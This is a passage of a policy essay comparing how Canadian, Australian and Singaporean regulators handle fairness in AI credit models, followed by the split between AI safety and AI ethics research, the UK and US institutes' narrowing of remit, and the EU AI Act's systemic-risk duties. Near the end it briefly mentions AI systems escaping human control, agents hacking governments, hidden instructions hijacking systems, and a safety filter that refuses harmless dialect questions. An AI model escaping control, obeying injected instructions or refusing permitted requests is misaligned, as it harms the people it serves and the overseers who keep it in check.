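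Canada's prudential and consumer agencies work together on AI. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) is the prudential regulator for banks and insurers under federal law. The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) checks whether those firms obey federal consumer protection laws, codes of conduct and their own public commitments (FCAC, *Annual report 2024 to 2025*).

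In December 2023 the two agencies sent financial institutions a voluntary questionnaire, and in September 2024 they published a joint report on AI risks (OSFI, 2024). About 30 percent of institutions used AI in 2019 and about 50 percent in 2023, and 70 percent expected to by 2026. Institutions were already using it for decisions that matter to customers, including credit, pricing and insurance claims.

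OSFI and FCAC offered practices for reducing the risks but stated that these "are not meant to serve as guidance". They acknowledged difficult trade-offs, such as the one between protecting customers' privacy and making sure that a model is unbiased. An accurate bias test needs data on race, which create a privacy risk even if customers agree to provide them. The agencies mentioned that the EU's AI Act already had an exception for such testing, but they could not have created one in Canada because neither is the country's privacy regulator.

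The joint report is weaker on bias. The agencies wrote that some apparent bias is unavoidable when a firm sorts customers by risk using lawful variables. That may be true of a particular set of variables, but the Upstart monitor argued that a different set might perform as well with smaller gaps. It is premature to call a gap unavoidable before anyone has looked for an alternative. Although one of them is a consumer agency, the agencies also described the consequences of discriminatory bias as reputational, legal and business risks to the institution. Michael Barr criticized American bank supervisors for the same habit.

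Firms told the agencies they wanted clearer and more consistent rules. Many were waiting for OSFI's new model risk guideline and a federal AI bill before committing themselves. The bill then died in Parliament.

### Two workshops, two weeks apart

The agencies promised to develop more specific best practices through the Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence (FIFAI), which OSFI had started in 2022 with the Global Risk Institute, a research organisation in Toronto. They conceded in their joint report that the four principles from the forum's first round (explainability, data, governance and ethics) might not have dealt sufficiently with practical trade-offs.

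The second round ran from May to November 2025 and drew more than 170 people from banks, insurers, consumer groups, universities and government. The organisers split its four workshops roughly by mandate. According to the Global Risk Institute's *FIFAI II* summary, OSFI, the finance department and the Bank of Canada hosted the financial stability workshop with the institute on October 29. Participants discussed dependence on outside suppliers, volatile markets and job losses. FCAC and the institute hosted the consumer protection workshop on November 13, where participants discussed transparency, bias and fraud.

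If the consumer agency had been a host in October, someone might have asked what happens to loan applicants when a bank tightens its model in a recession. Some people may well have attended both, but a workshop on stability will mostly produce conclusions about stability.

The final report came out in March 2026. A disclaimer on OSFI's *FIFAI II* page states that the report reflects the views of individual speakers and participants and is not guidance from any of the public bodies involved. The report's advice has five headings: awareness, guardrails, innovation, learning and ecosystem resiliency. The guardrails include human oversight of high-impact decisions and "appropriate consumer outcomes". The advice does not settle whether a bank should choose Model A or Model B.

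In its statement *Final report from the second Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the consumer agency FCAC mainly emphasized that institutions remain accountable for what their AI does to consumers. It also stressed teaching consumers about AI, which could help them avoid fraud but would not let a refused applicant find out whether the bank's model overestimates defaults among people like them.

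### What Canada's model risk guideline leaves out

During the forum's discussions, OSFI was writing *Guideline E-23*, which banks will have to follow. It sets expectations for model risk management at all federally regulated financial institutions, including their AI models. OSFI published the final version on September 11, 2025, as the law firm Blakes reports, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The 2017 version covered only deposit-taking institutions.

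OSFI defines model risk as the risk of "adverse financial impact" on the institution, such as inadequate capital, losses or reputational damage. It addresses bias mainly by expecting banks to consider, when deciding to build an AI model, whether the model could lead to biased outcomes or negative social and ethical effects, and, when choosing data, that unwanted bias can make a model's results unfair, "with associated reputational risks". OSFI sets no limit on gaps between groups and does not mention FCAC.

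A Canadian bank, like a British one, can count "customer impacts" when it rates how risky a model is, and a higher rating means more frequent and more thorough reviews. In this one respect, applicants in both countries do better than under the American guidance of April 2026.

It is less clear how a model review under OSFI's Guideline E-23 would help borrowers. The bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has safeguards in place or if the people responsible for the model justify using it. If the model overestimated defaults among recent immigrants, the bank could explain that this group is a small share of its borrowers and that the error makes its forecasts more cautious. OSFI, like the ECB, would have little reason of its own to object.

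During the consultation, firms asked how far downstream they should look for a model's risks. OSFI responded by removing the explicit reference to downstream risks, which for a credit model include risks to the applicant, and letting each institution decide what was reasonable.

OSFI describes the guideline more broadly in its public summary, the *Backgrounder*, where it says that model risk can affect consumer protection and that the guideline helps protect Canadians from harm when models fail. Both statements may be true in practice, since a bank that documents and tests its models properly will catch some errors that hurt customers. But examiners will work from the guideline itself, which defines model risk in terms of the institution.

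The fairness of a credit model therefore falls to the consumer agency and its laws, but only in part, because complaints of discrimination by a bank go to the Canadian Human Rights Commission. OSFI and FCAC's documented cooperation has produced a shared questionnaire, a shared report and a series of workshops. They have published no joint instruction to any bank, and only one of them issued the binding expectations.

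### Australia: one accountability law, separate AI work

Australia's "twin peaks" model divides financial regulation between the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the conduct regulator. After a royal commission exposed widespread misconduct in banking, Parliament required them to cooperate and share information. They also jointly administer the Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2024 and requires banks to name the executives responsible for each part of the business. The regime is a better example of combining the two mandates than any forum, because both regulators enforce the same law. It does not specify how the responsible executive should balance defaults against approvals.

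APRA and ASIC have mostly worked separately on AI. ASIC reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and advice firms for its October 2024 report, *Beware the gap*. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered consumer fairness or bias. APRA has relied largely on standards that apply to any technology, including the operational risk standard in force since July 2025. A bank could follow that standard closely, with good backups and well-supervised suppliers, and still have no policy on fairness to consumers.

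Australia also has a Digital Platform Regulators Forum, which began in 2022 and has published working papers on algorithms and large language models. Its members are the competition, communications, privacy and online safety regulators. Neither APRA nor ASIC belongs to it, so it deals with credit models even less than the British forum does, which includes the FCA.

### Advice without a decision

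A weakness of all these forums is that they can advise but not decide, so nobody can settle a disagreement between members. The Hub's procedure gave the most cautious regulator an advantage, because every regulator involved had to approve an answer. The DRCF reports that each accepted applicant got a response on all the issues on which the regulators "were able to provide a position". Applicants presumably got no answer on issues where the regulators could not agree.

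There is a decent case for forums that cannot overrule their members. Legislators gave each regulator its own powers, and a committee of officials that could overrule a regulator would be changing the law without a vote. Most firms also do not need a ruling. The Hub's applicants were mainly small businesses, and many did not know which rules applied to them. A forum can tell them, and its members may discover contradictions in their own rules as they do so. Members can also take a joint position when they agree, as the ICO and the CMA did on foundation models. A forum costs far less than reorganising the regulators.

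The reply works for the start-up with the note-taking software but not for a large bank with two credit models. The bank's lawyers have already read both rulebooks and need a decision, which no forum described here has offered. A forum could still help without any new powers by publishing the questions on which its members disagree. Parliament would then know what it needed to settle, and a bank would know that the regulators had not overlooked those questions.

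### Singapore's single authority

MAS is Singapore's central bank and also supervises the country's banks, insurers, securities firms and payment companies. If its prudential staff prefer Model A and its conduct staff prefer Model B, its management can settle the disagreement, though probably not in public.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) began with fairness. In 2018 it published voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for firms that use AI and data analytics. Under the fairness principles, a firm's AI decisions should not systematically disadvantage any individual or group unless the firm can justify those decisions. The firm should also be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs, and should regularly check its models for accuracy and unintentional bias. The justification requirement is close to the test for disparate impact,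 but without a search for a less discriminatory alternative.

A consortium called Veritas, which MAS set up with banks and technology companies, then turned the principles into a method that a bank could apply to a model. It published its first case studies, on credit scoring and customer marketing, in January 2021. Assessors describe the model's purpose, look for bias in the data, measure how much the model disadvantages particular groups, justify any use of personal attributes and plan how to monitor it. As part of the measurement, they must also state which other trade-offs between fairness and the firm's commercial goals were achievable, and why the firm chose the one it did.

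A bank choosing between Models A and B would therefore have to write down how far Model B narrows the gap in approvals and how many defaults it adds. If it kept Model A, it would have to explain why. The method sets no maximum gap, so the bank would still choose, but a supervisor could read its reasons and disagree. Most of the cases so far lacked such a record, and Upstart's monitor had to spend years producing something similar from outside the company.

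Because Veritas is voluntary, only firms already willing to examine their models take part. A case study also shows that a method can work on one model, but not that banks use it on all their models.

### Whether fairness kept its weight

On November 13, 2025, MAS proposed a much broader set of guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) reproduces the announcement. The guidelines cover oversight of AI, a firm's systems and policies for managing its risks, controls over each AI system from development onward, and the skills and capacity the firm should have.

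The soundness guidance came from the same body that had written the fairness principles, so it is a reasonable test of what happens to fairness when one authority holds both mandates. The guidance kept fairness as one control among many, and Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists it alongside data management, transparency, human oversight, testing, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. In 2018 fairness had been the first of only four principles.

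MAS believes that generative AI and AI agents worsen existing problems such as model error and bias, and add new ones such as made-up answers, leaked data and hidden instructions that hijack a system, according to Mondaq. A bank's risk team with a limited budget may well start with the dangers that could embarrass the bank soonest.

But the control now has more force. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Understanding the MAS Consultation Paper on AI risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2025) describes the proposals as more rigorous than the 2018 principles, and Mondaq describes a move toward standards that can be assessed. MAS guidelines are not law, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's view of how risky the firm is. The older principles remain in place, since MAS intends the guidelines to complement them, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* notes. Fairness, which was only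 a suggestion to banks under those principles, would become a supervisory expectation once the guidelines take effect.

On paper, fairness is now less prominent but has more force, which seems better for applicants overall. Whether they benefit in practice depends on what supervisors ask, which MAS does not publish. There is no public case of MAS making a bank change a credit model because the model was unfair.

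Comparing Canada with Singapore suggests that a regulator's mandate affects how it treats fairness in AI. Canada's OSFI and Singapore's MAS finished or proposed AI risk texts within about two months of each other. OSFI, which has no consumer mandate, treated unfair results mainly as a risk to the bank's reputation, while MAS, which has one, made fairness a control in its own right. But two documents are weak evidence, and other countries don't fit the pattern. Britain's PRA has no conduct mandate but still lets banks rank a model by the number of customers it affects. The OCC examines smaller American banks for both soundness and consumer compliance, but in April 2026 it withdrew the guide that had treated the two together.

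The American case also points to the main risk of relying on a single authority: one change of leadership or policy can remove the fairness rules everywhere at once. Separate regulators, which are meant to protect against this, did not do so in the United States. The consumer bureau dropped disparate impact within days of the bank regulators narrowing their definition of model risk, because both were carrying out the same administration's policies. Separation protects fairness rules only if the conduct regulator is independent enough to keep them when government policy changes.

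Singapore will not provide evidence either way for some time. The consultation closed on January 31, 2026, and MAS proposed giving firms 12 months to adapt after it issued the final guidelines, according to Linklaters. On that schedule, supervisors would not hold banks to the new fairness control before 2027.

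## Researchers and institutes concerned with catastrophic risk and with present harm

Researchers who study the dangers of AI are divided in much the same way as regulators. The AI safety community is associated mainly with catastrophic risk, such as AI systems that escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. The AI ethics community works mainly on justice and present harms, such as biased credit models. Both want governments to restrain AI companies, but they compete for money, talent and political attention. Since 2025 the British and American governments have told their AI institutes to concentrate on security.

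### Two statements and the replies

The best-known quarrel started with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter, which gathered more than 31,000 signatures, warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". It also asked for new regulators, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

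The first work the letter cited was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They endorsed some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They listed exploited workers, mass data theft, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The complaint was a little unfair, since the letter did mention propaganda and jobs, though not exploited workers or data theft. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

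In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The press release also calls it crucial to address the harms people already feel, but the signed statement does not mention them. The editors of *Nature* soon urged everyone to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that demand.

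The two sides sometimes campaigned together. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led group, published a joint letter asking for three US policies that would address both present harms and emerging threats.

### The case for putting present harms first

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the main complaint about AI safety the "distraction argument". The argument is that funding, talent and attention are limited, so whatever goes to an unlikely future disaster is not available for people whom AI is harming now, who often belong to marginalized groups. Those people have to wait for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative risks. The present harms are also the ones that regulators already know how to measure and reduce. For example, a tester can count how many Black applicants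 a credit model refuses and then look for a better model.

Gebru and colleagues also argued that when people talk about AI as a powerful mind, they blame the software for what it does and forget the company that built it. They said such talk makes people trust its output too readily. They wanted regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for their products.

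The third and weakest version concerns hype. It holds that warnings about superhuman AI make the technology sound impressive, which attracts investment and draws attention away from its faults. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) criticize this argument step by step. They offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's release caused both the investment and the fear. They accept that technology executives who promote self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they question whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

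These objections don't refute the argument from limited resources. If a government has ten people who can test AI models and assigns all ten to weapons risks, nobody tests for bias, whatever the reason for the choice.

It is harder now to call the catastrophic risks hypothetical, as Gebru and colleagues did in 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) mentions headlines about AI agents hacking governments as something its readers would recognize. But the point about responsibility still stands, because companies built and released those agents.

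### The case for preparing for catastrophe

A wrongly refused borrower can complain, and a regulator who sees enough complaints can make the lender fix its model. A large enough disaster may leave no chance to fix anything, so people have to prepare before there is much evidence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compared such risks to pandemics, which most people ignored before COVID-19. The title *Big bang, low bar* sums up the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention. Insurance relies on the same reasoning. The principle's weakness is that any sufficiently frightening scenario can qualify, so someone still has to decide which scenarios deserve money.

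Safety researchers also complain that some ethics proposals are hard to act on, a complaint Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument". An engineer told that a system should be "just" or "inclusive" may not know what to change in its design or training.

Suppose a bank tells its developers to make a credit model fair to two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A, 800 people would repay, and in group B, 700 would. A perfectly accurate model approves exactly those people, but its adverse impact ratio is 700 ÷ 800, or 0.875, which is below the 0.90 threshold that Upstart's monitor used. To equalize approvals, the developers would have to accept 100 people in group B who would default or refuse 100 in group A who would repay. The bank's instruction does not specify whether "fair" means approving exactly those who would repay or approving both groups equally.

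An ethics researcher would answer that the real question is which of the two to choose, and that leaving the choice to engineers only hides it. The researcher might also ask why group B repays less often, since past discrimination may be part of the reason. The field has also produced plenty of precise instructions. The Upstart monitor had numerical thresholds and a method of searching for fairer models, but it could not settle how much accuracy to give up, and more technical detail would not have helped.

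Safety advocates can be vague too. Mitchell pointed out that the pause letter did not make clear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", which was the condition for the moratorium.

### How far apart the communities are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide between safety and ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used 216 keywords and a language model to narrow them down to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified 2,874 of these as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed.

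They then mapped co-authorships, leaving out anyone with a single paper, and found that 83.1 percent of the links joined people in the same community. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 percent when they reassigned the labels at random.

The divide is real, but the 83.1 percent figure probably exaggerates it. The study labels people by the papers they write, so writing a safety paper together automatically makes two people look more alike. Assigning labels at random does not correct for this. The study also counts 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with its description of two closed communities.

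Its claim that a few well-connected people hold the communities together needs similar care, because most research networks depend on a few prolific people. The top 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, compared with 52.9 percent with random labels. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the figure fell to zero in the real network and in both random comparisons.

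In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, some of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field and how far it combines the two.

By these scores, 95.4 percent of the papers were "disengaged". Of the other 163, 72 presented the two sets of concerns side by side without working through the differences, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, and 75 percent of them never mentioned it, compared with 60 percent of safety papers.

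Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a low score shows only that a paper says little or nothing about the other field. A paper about a bug in a speech-recognition system has no particular reason to discuss human extinction. The two researchers at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores, and agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. The split among the 163 papers is therefore approximate, but the finding that few papers discuss the other field at length would hold even if the scoring had fairly large errors.

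### Whether warnings of extinction lower concern about bias

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans.

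Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

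The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have been lower than the control group's.

| Effect on ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
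|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (scale of 1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many produces some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The one decrease, of 0.42 points, narrowly missed significance. That decrease is the only support here for the distraction argument, and it did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and partly designed to repeat the second. Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

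This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate both risks nine out of ten, while a ministry that hires one more weapons expert may have to do without a fairness expert. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, whereas ministers and foundations have heard these warnings for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

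Studies of research papers cannot fill this gap, because co-authorship shows who works with whom, but not who would have received a grant if the other community had not existed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study, although they think funding and other economic interests may be the main cause of the most hostile exchanges.

Even good funding figures would be hard to interpret. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on bias research and $5 million on catastrophic risk. Two years later it spends $50 million on catastrophic risk and the same $10 million on bias research, whose share of the total has fallen from 67 percent to 17 percent. Whether this counts as distraction depends on where the extra $45 million would otherwise have gone, which only the foundation's staff could say.

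Safety campaigners may have their own reasons to talk about present harm. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, based partly on a test of messages on 1,063 people. They also argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

### Proposals for cooperation

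Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made the least demanding proposal in a 2021 article in *AI and Ethics*. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons, just as judges with different moral theories can agree on a verdict. One researcher might support compulsory audits of AI companies because of discrimination and another because of the risk of biological weapons, without either having to persuade the other. The agreement would be harder to keep if auditors had time to test for only one of the two.

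Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the two communities cooperate on shared problems without having to share a worldview. Both communities doubt that current tests of AI models measure what they are supposed to measure. Both find that protections work only under certain conditions and that a safeguard against one harm sometimes causes another. For example, filters that reduce toxic language have made some models less fair to marginalized groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study such side effects systematically and to record who bears them.

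The two fields could also share tools. Safety researchers have developed methods for examining the internal workings of neural networks, which Roytburg and Miller suggest using for bias audits. These methods might have helped the Upstart monitor, which could not determine whether the lending model had combined harmless inputs into a hidden proxy for race. Much technical work remains, however. None of the 59 papers that tried to connect the fields dealt with making models robust against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

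Another approach is to argue that present harms can lead to catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse, for instance if AI-generated propaganda stopped governments from cooperating in a pandemic. The Future of Life Institute cited this paper in its pause letter. The argument gives safety funders a reason to pay for work on some present harms, but it ranks those harms by how much they contribute to a disaster, so a few thousand unfair loan refusals would come near the bottom.

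Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want to remove the boundary between research on catastrophic risk and research on present harm by defining AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This would include work on bias, privacy and lost jobs. They argue that the definition matters because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom politicians consult as experts. On their definition, a government that wanted advice on AI safety would have to invite researchers who study social harms too, and funders would judge each project on its merits. But the definition gives no way to compare the merits of work on a fairer credit model with those of research that might prevent a war.

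The main objection is that merging the communities would reduce diversity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that separate groups can pursue independent lines of inquiry, which a forced synthesis might dilute. They also warn against treating a real conflict of values as a misunderstanding. In a merged field, the better-funded side would probably set the agenda, and there might be no separate group of researchers left to object. Michael Taylor argued for separate financial regulators for a similar reason, as he wanted conflicts to be visible. The objection is strongest against a single definition and weakest against joint work on particular problems, which leaves both communities in place.

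Because the two communities work separately, their researchers repeat each other's work and miss problems that neither community covers. Modest cooperation seems better than a merger, partly because nobody has evidence that a merged field would handle present harms any better.

### Britain's institute drops bias

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to assess the risks of advanced AI. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

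Fortune (2025) reported that the government also said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had concentrated on security from the start. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Kyle, too, said its work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among those alarmed. If Kyle and Hogarth were right, the institute had done little about bias before, and the announcement mostly ended the expectation that it would do more.

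The institute's new remit covers both present and future harms, including fraud and child sexual abuse, which are hurting individuals now. It leaves out unfair treatment by the companies and public bodies that use AI. Other British authorities, including the Equality and Human Rights Commission, still deal with that, but unlike the institute, they generally do not test new models before release.

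The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science and technology department. In 2026 it compared the hacking abilities of AI models and found that the leading freely downloadable ones performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. It has also run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. In October it joined the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre in announcing new national defences (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

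Cavanaugh and Camilleri rate the institute highly and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But they note that it has no legal power to make companies share those models and depends on the companies' goodwill. Returning bias to its remit would therefore not guarantee any bias tests, because a company could decline them.

### The American institute's two new names

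The US government created its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The department wanted the center to be industry's main government contact for testing AI, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

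In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The center is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which are almost word for word those of 2025. They include evaluating American and foreign systems, looking for back doors in the foreign ones, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. None of them mentions bias, discrimination or consumers.

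Before the second change, a presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center, the first of which was helping AI spread through the US economy. The others were promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. NIST's list of updates includes the center's recent evaluations of three Chinese models. CAISSI is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on how to measure "uplift", the amount by which an AI system improves a person's performance on a task.

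National security was the clearest winner in both countries. It is less clear that the safety community won and the ethics community lost, because Kyle's examples and the American list of risks both leave out the safety community's most distinctive worry, AI that escapes human control. The American limit to "demonstrable" risks also makes it harder to argue for work on dangers that have not yet appeared.

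### Europe's separate track for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act addresses both present harm and catastrophic risk, in separate parts. Credit scoring falls under its rules for high-risk systems. Another chapter covers general-purpose models, and Articles 51, 52 and 55 single out the most capable of these as posing "systemic risk". As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

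Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU does not depend on the companies' consent, as the British and American institutes do.

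The Act's definition of systemic risk includes fairness, since it covers large-scale harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health, safety and security. But the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first draft had also listed large-scale discrimination. Signatories still have to consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, but the final code doesn't require all of them to assess discrimination. The code kept loss of control, which the British and American lists omit.

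Suppose a bank buys a lending tool built on one of these models, and the model misreads payment descriptions in Polish. The tool then overestimates Polish applicants' chance of default and wrongly refuses 3,000 of them a year. This is a serious matter under the high-risk rules, but one lender's refusals would probably not count as a systemic risk. If forty lenders bought tools built on the same model, their combined refusals might. Only someone with information from many lenders could see the pattern, and the Act requires national authorities to pass on to the European Central Bank only findings that matter for prudential supervision.

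### How far the comparison with banking holds

Both fields have people who could work in either, but not enough of them. Someone who can find out why a model helps a user build a weapon can often find out why another model refuses too many migrants. Both fields also need good data, honest tests and documentation. The closest match is with financial stability, where bank supervisors worry that forty sound banks could fail together because they all use the same model. Some AI researchers similarly worry that individually safe AI systems could fail together because they share components. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers across both fields that dealt with this kind of problem.

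Unlike bank regulators, the two research communities have no statutory mandates. A British bank regulator must consult its counterpart before it acts, and American law sets out what to do when two examiners disagree. No safety researcher has a duty to consult an ethics researcher, and neither can appeal. Funders and ministers settle disagreements by deciding what to fund, as Kyle did in 2025. The EU comes closest to the banking model, because its law assigns duties and names supervisors for both catastrophic risk and present harm.

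The evidence also differs. A bank with 50,000 past loans can count the defaults, and the EU's capital formula uses such records to estimate losses in an extremely bad year. No such records exist for extinction, so estimates usually rely on opinion. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. Such an estimate may be reasonable, but nobody can check it against past cases.

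This makes spending decisions hard to defend on either side. Suppose $10 million would pay for either audits that prevent 2,000 wrongful loan refusals a year or safety research that slightly lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. The research saves one life on average if it lowers that chance by one in a million, and a thousand lives if it lowers it by one in a thousand. A funder with no data to choose between those figures is mostly guessing and could justify either grant.

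The contrast is less sharp for some catastrophic risks. Testers can measure how well a model hacks, and real attacks are starting to produce loss figures, which is partly why bank supervisors have turned their attention to the most advanced models. Financial crises are rare as well, but there have been enough to study.

Banking's experience applies most directly when one setting in one system affects both harms. Suppose a company sets its chatbot's safety filter strictly. The filter stops 98 percent of requests for help with weapons, but it also refuses 4 percent of harmless questions in a minority dialect and 1 percent of those in standard English. A looser setting stops 95 percent of the weapons requests and refuses 1 percent of the harmless questions in the dialect and 0.5 percent of those in standard English. A bank that uses Singapore's Veritas method to choose between two credit models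 writes down the alternatives and why it rejected them. An AI company choosing between these settings could do the same without waiting for the two communities to agree.
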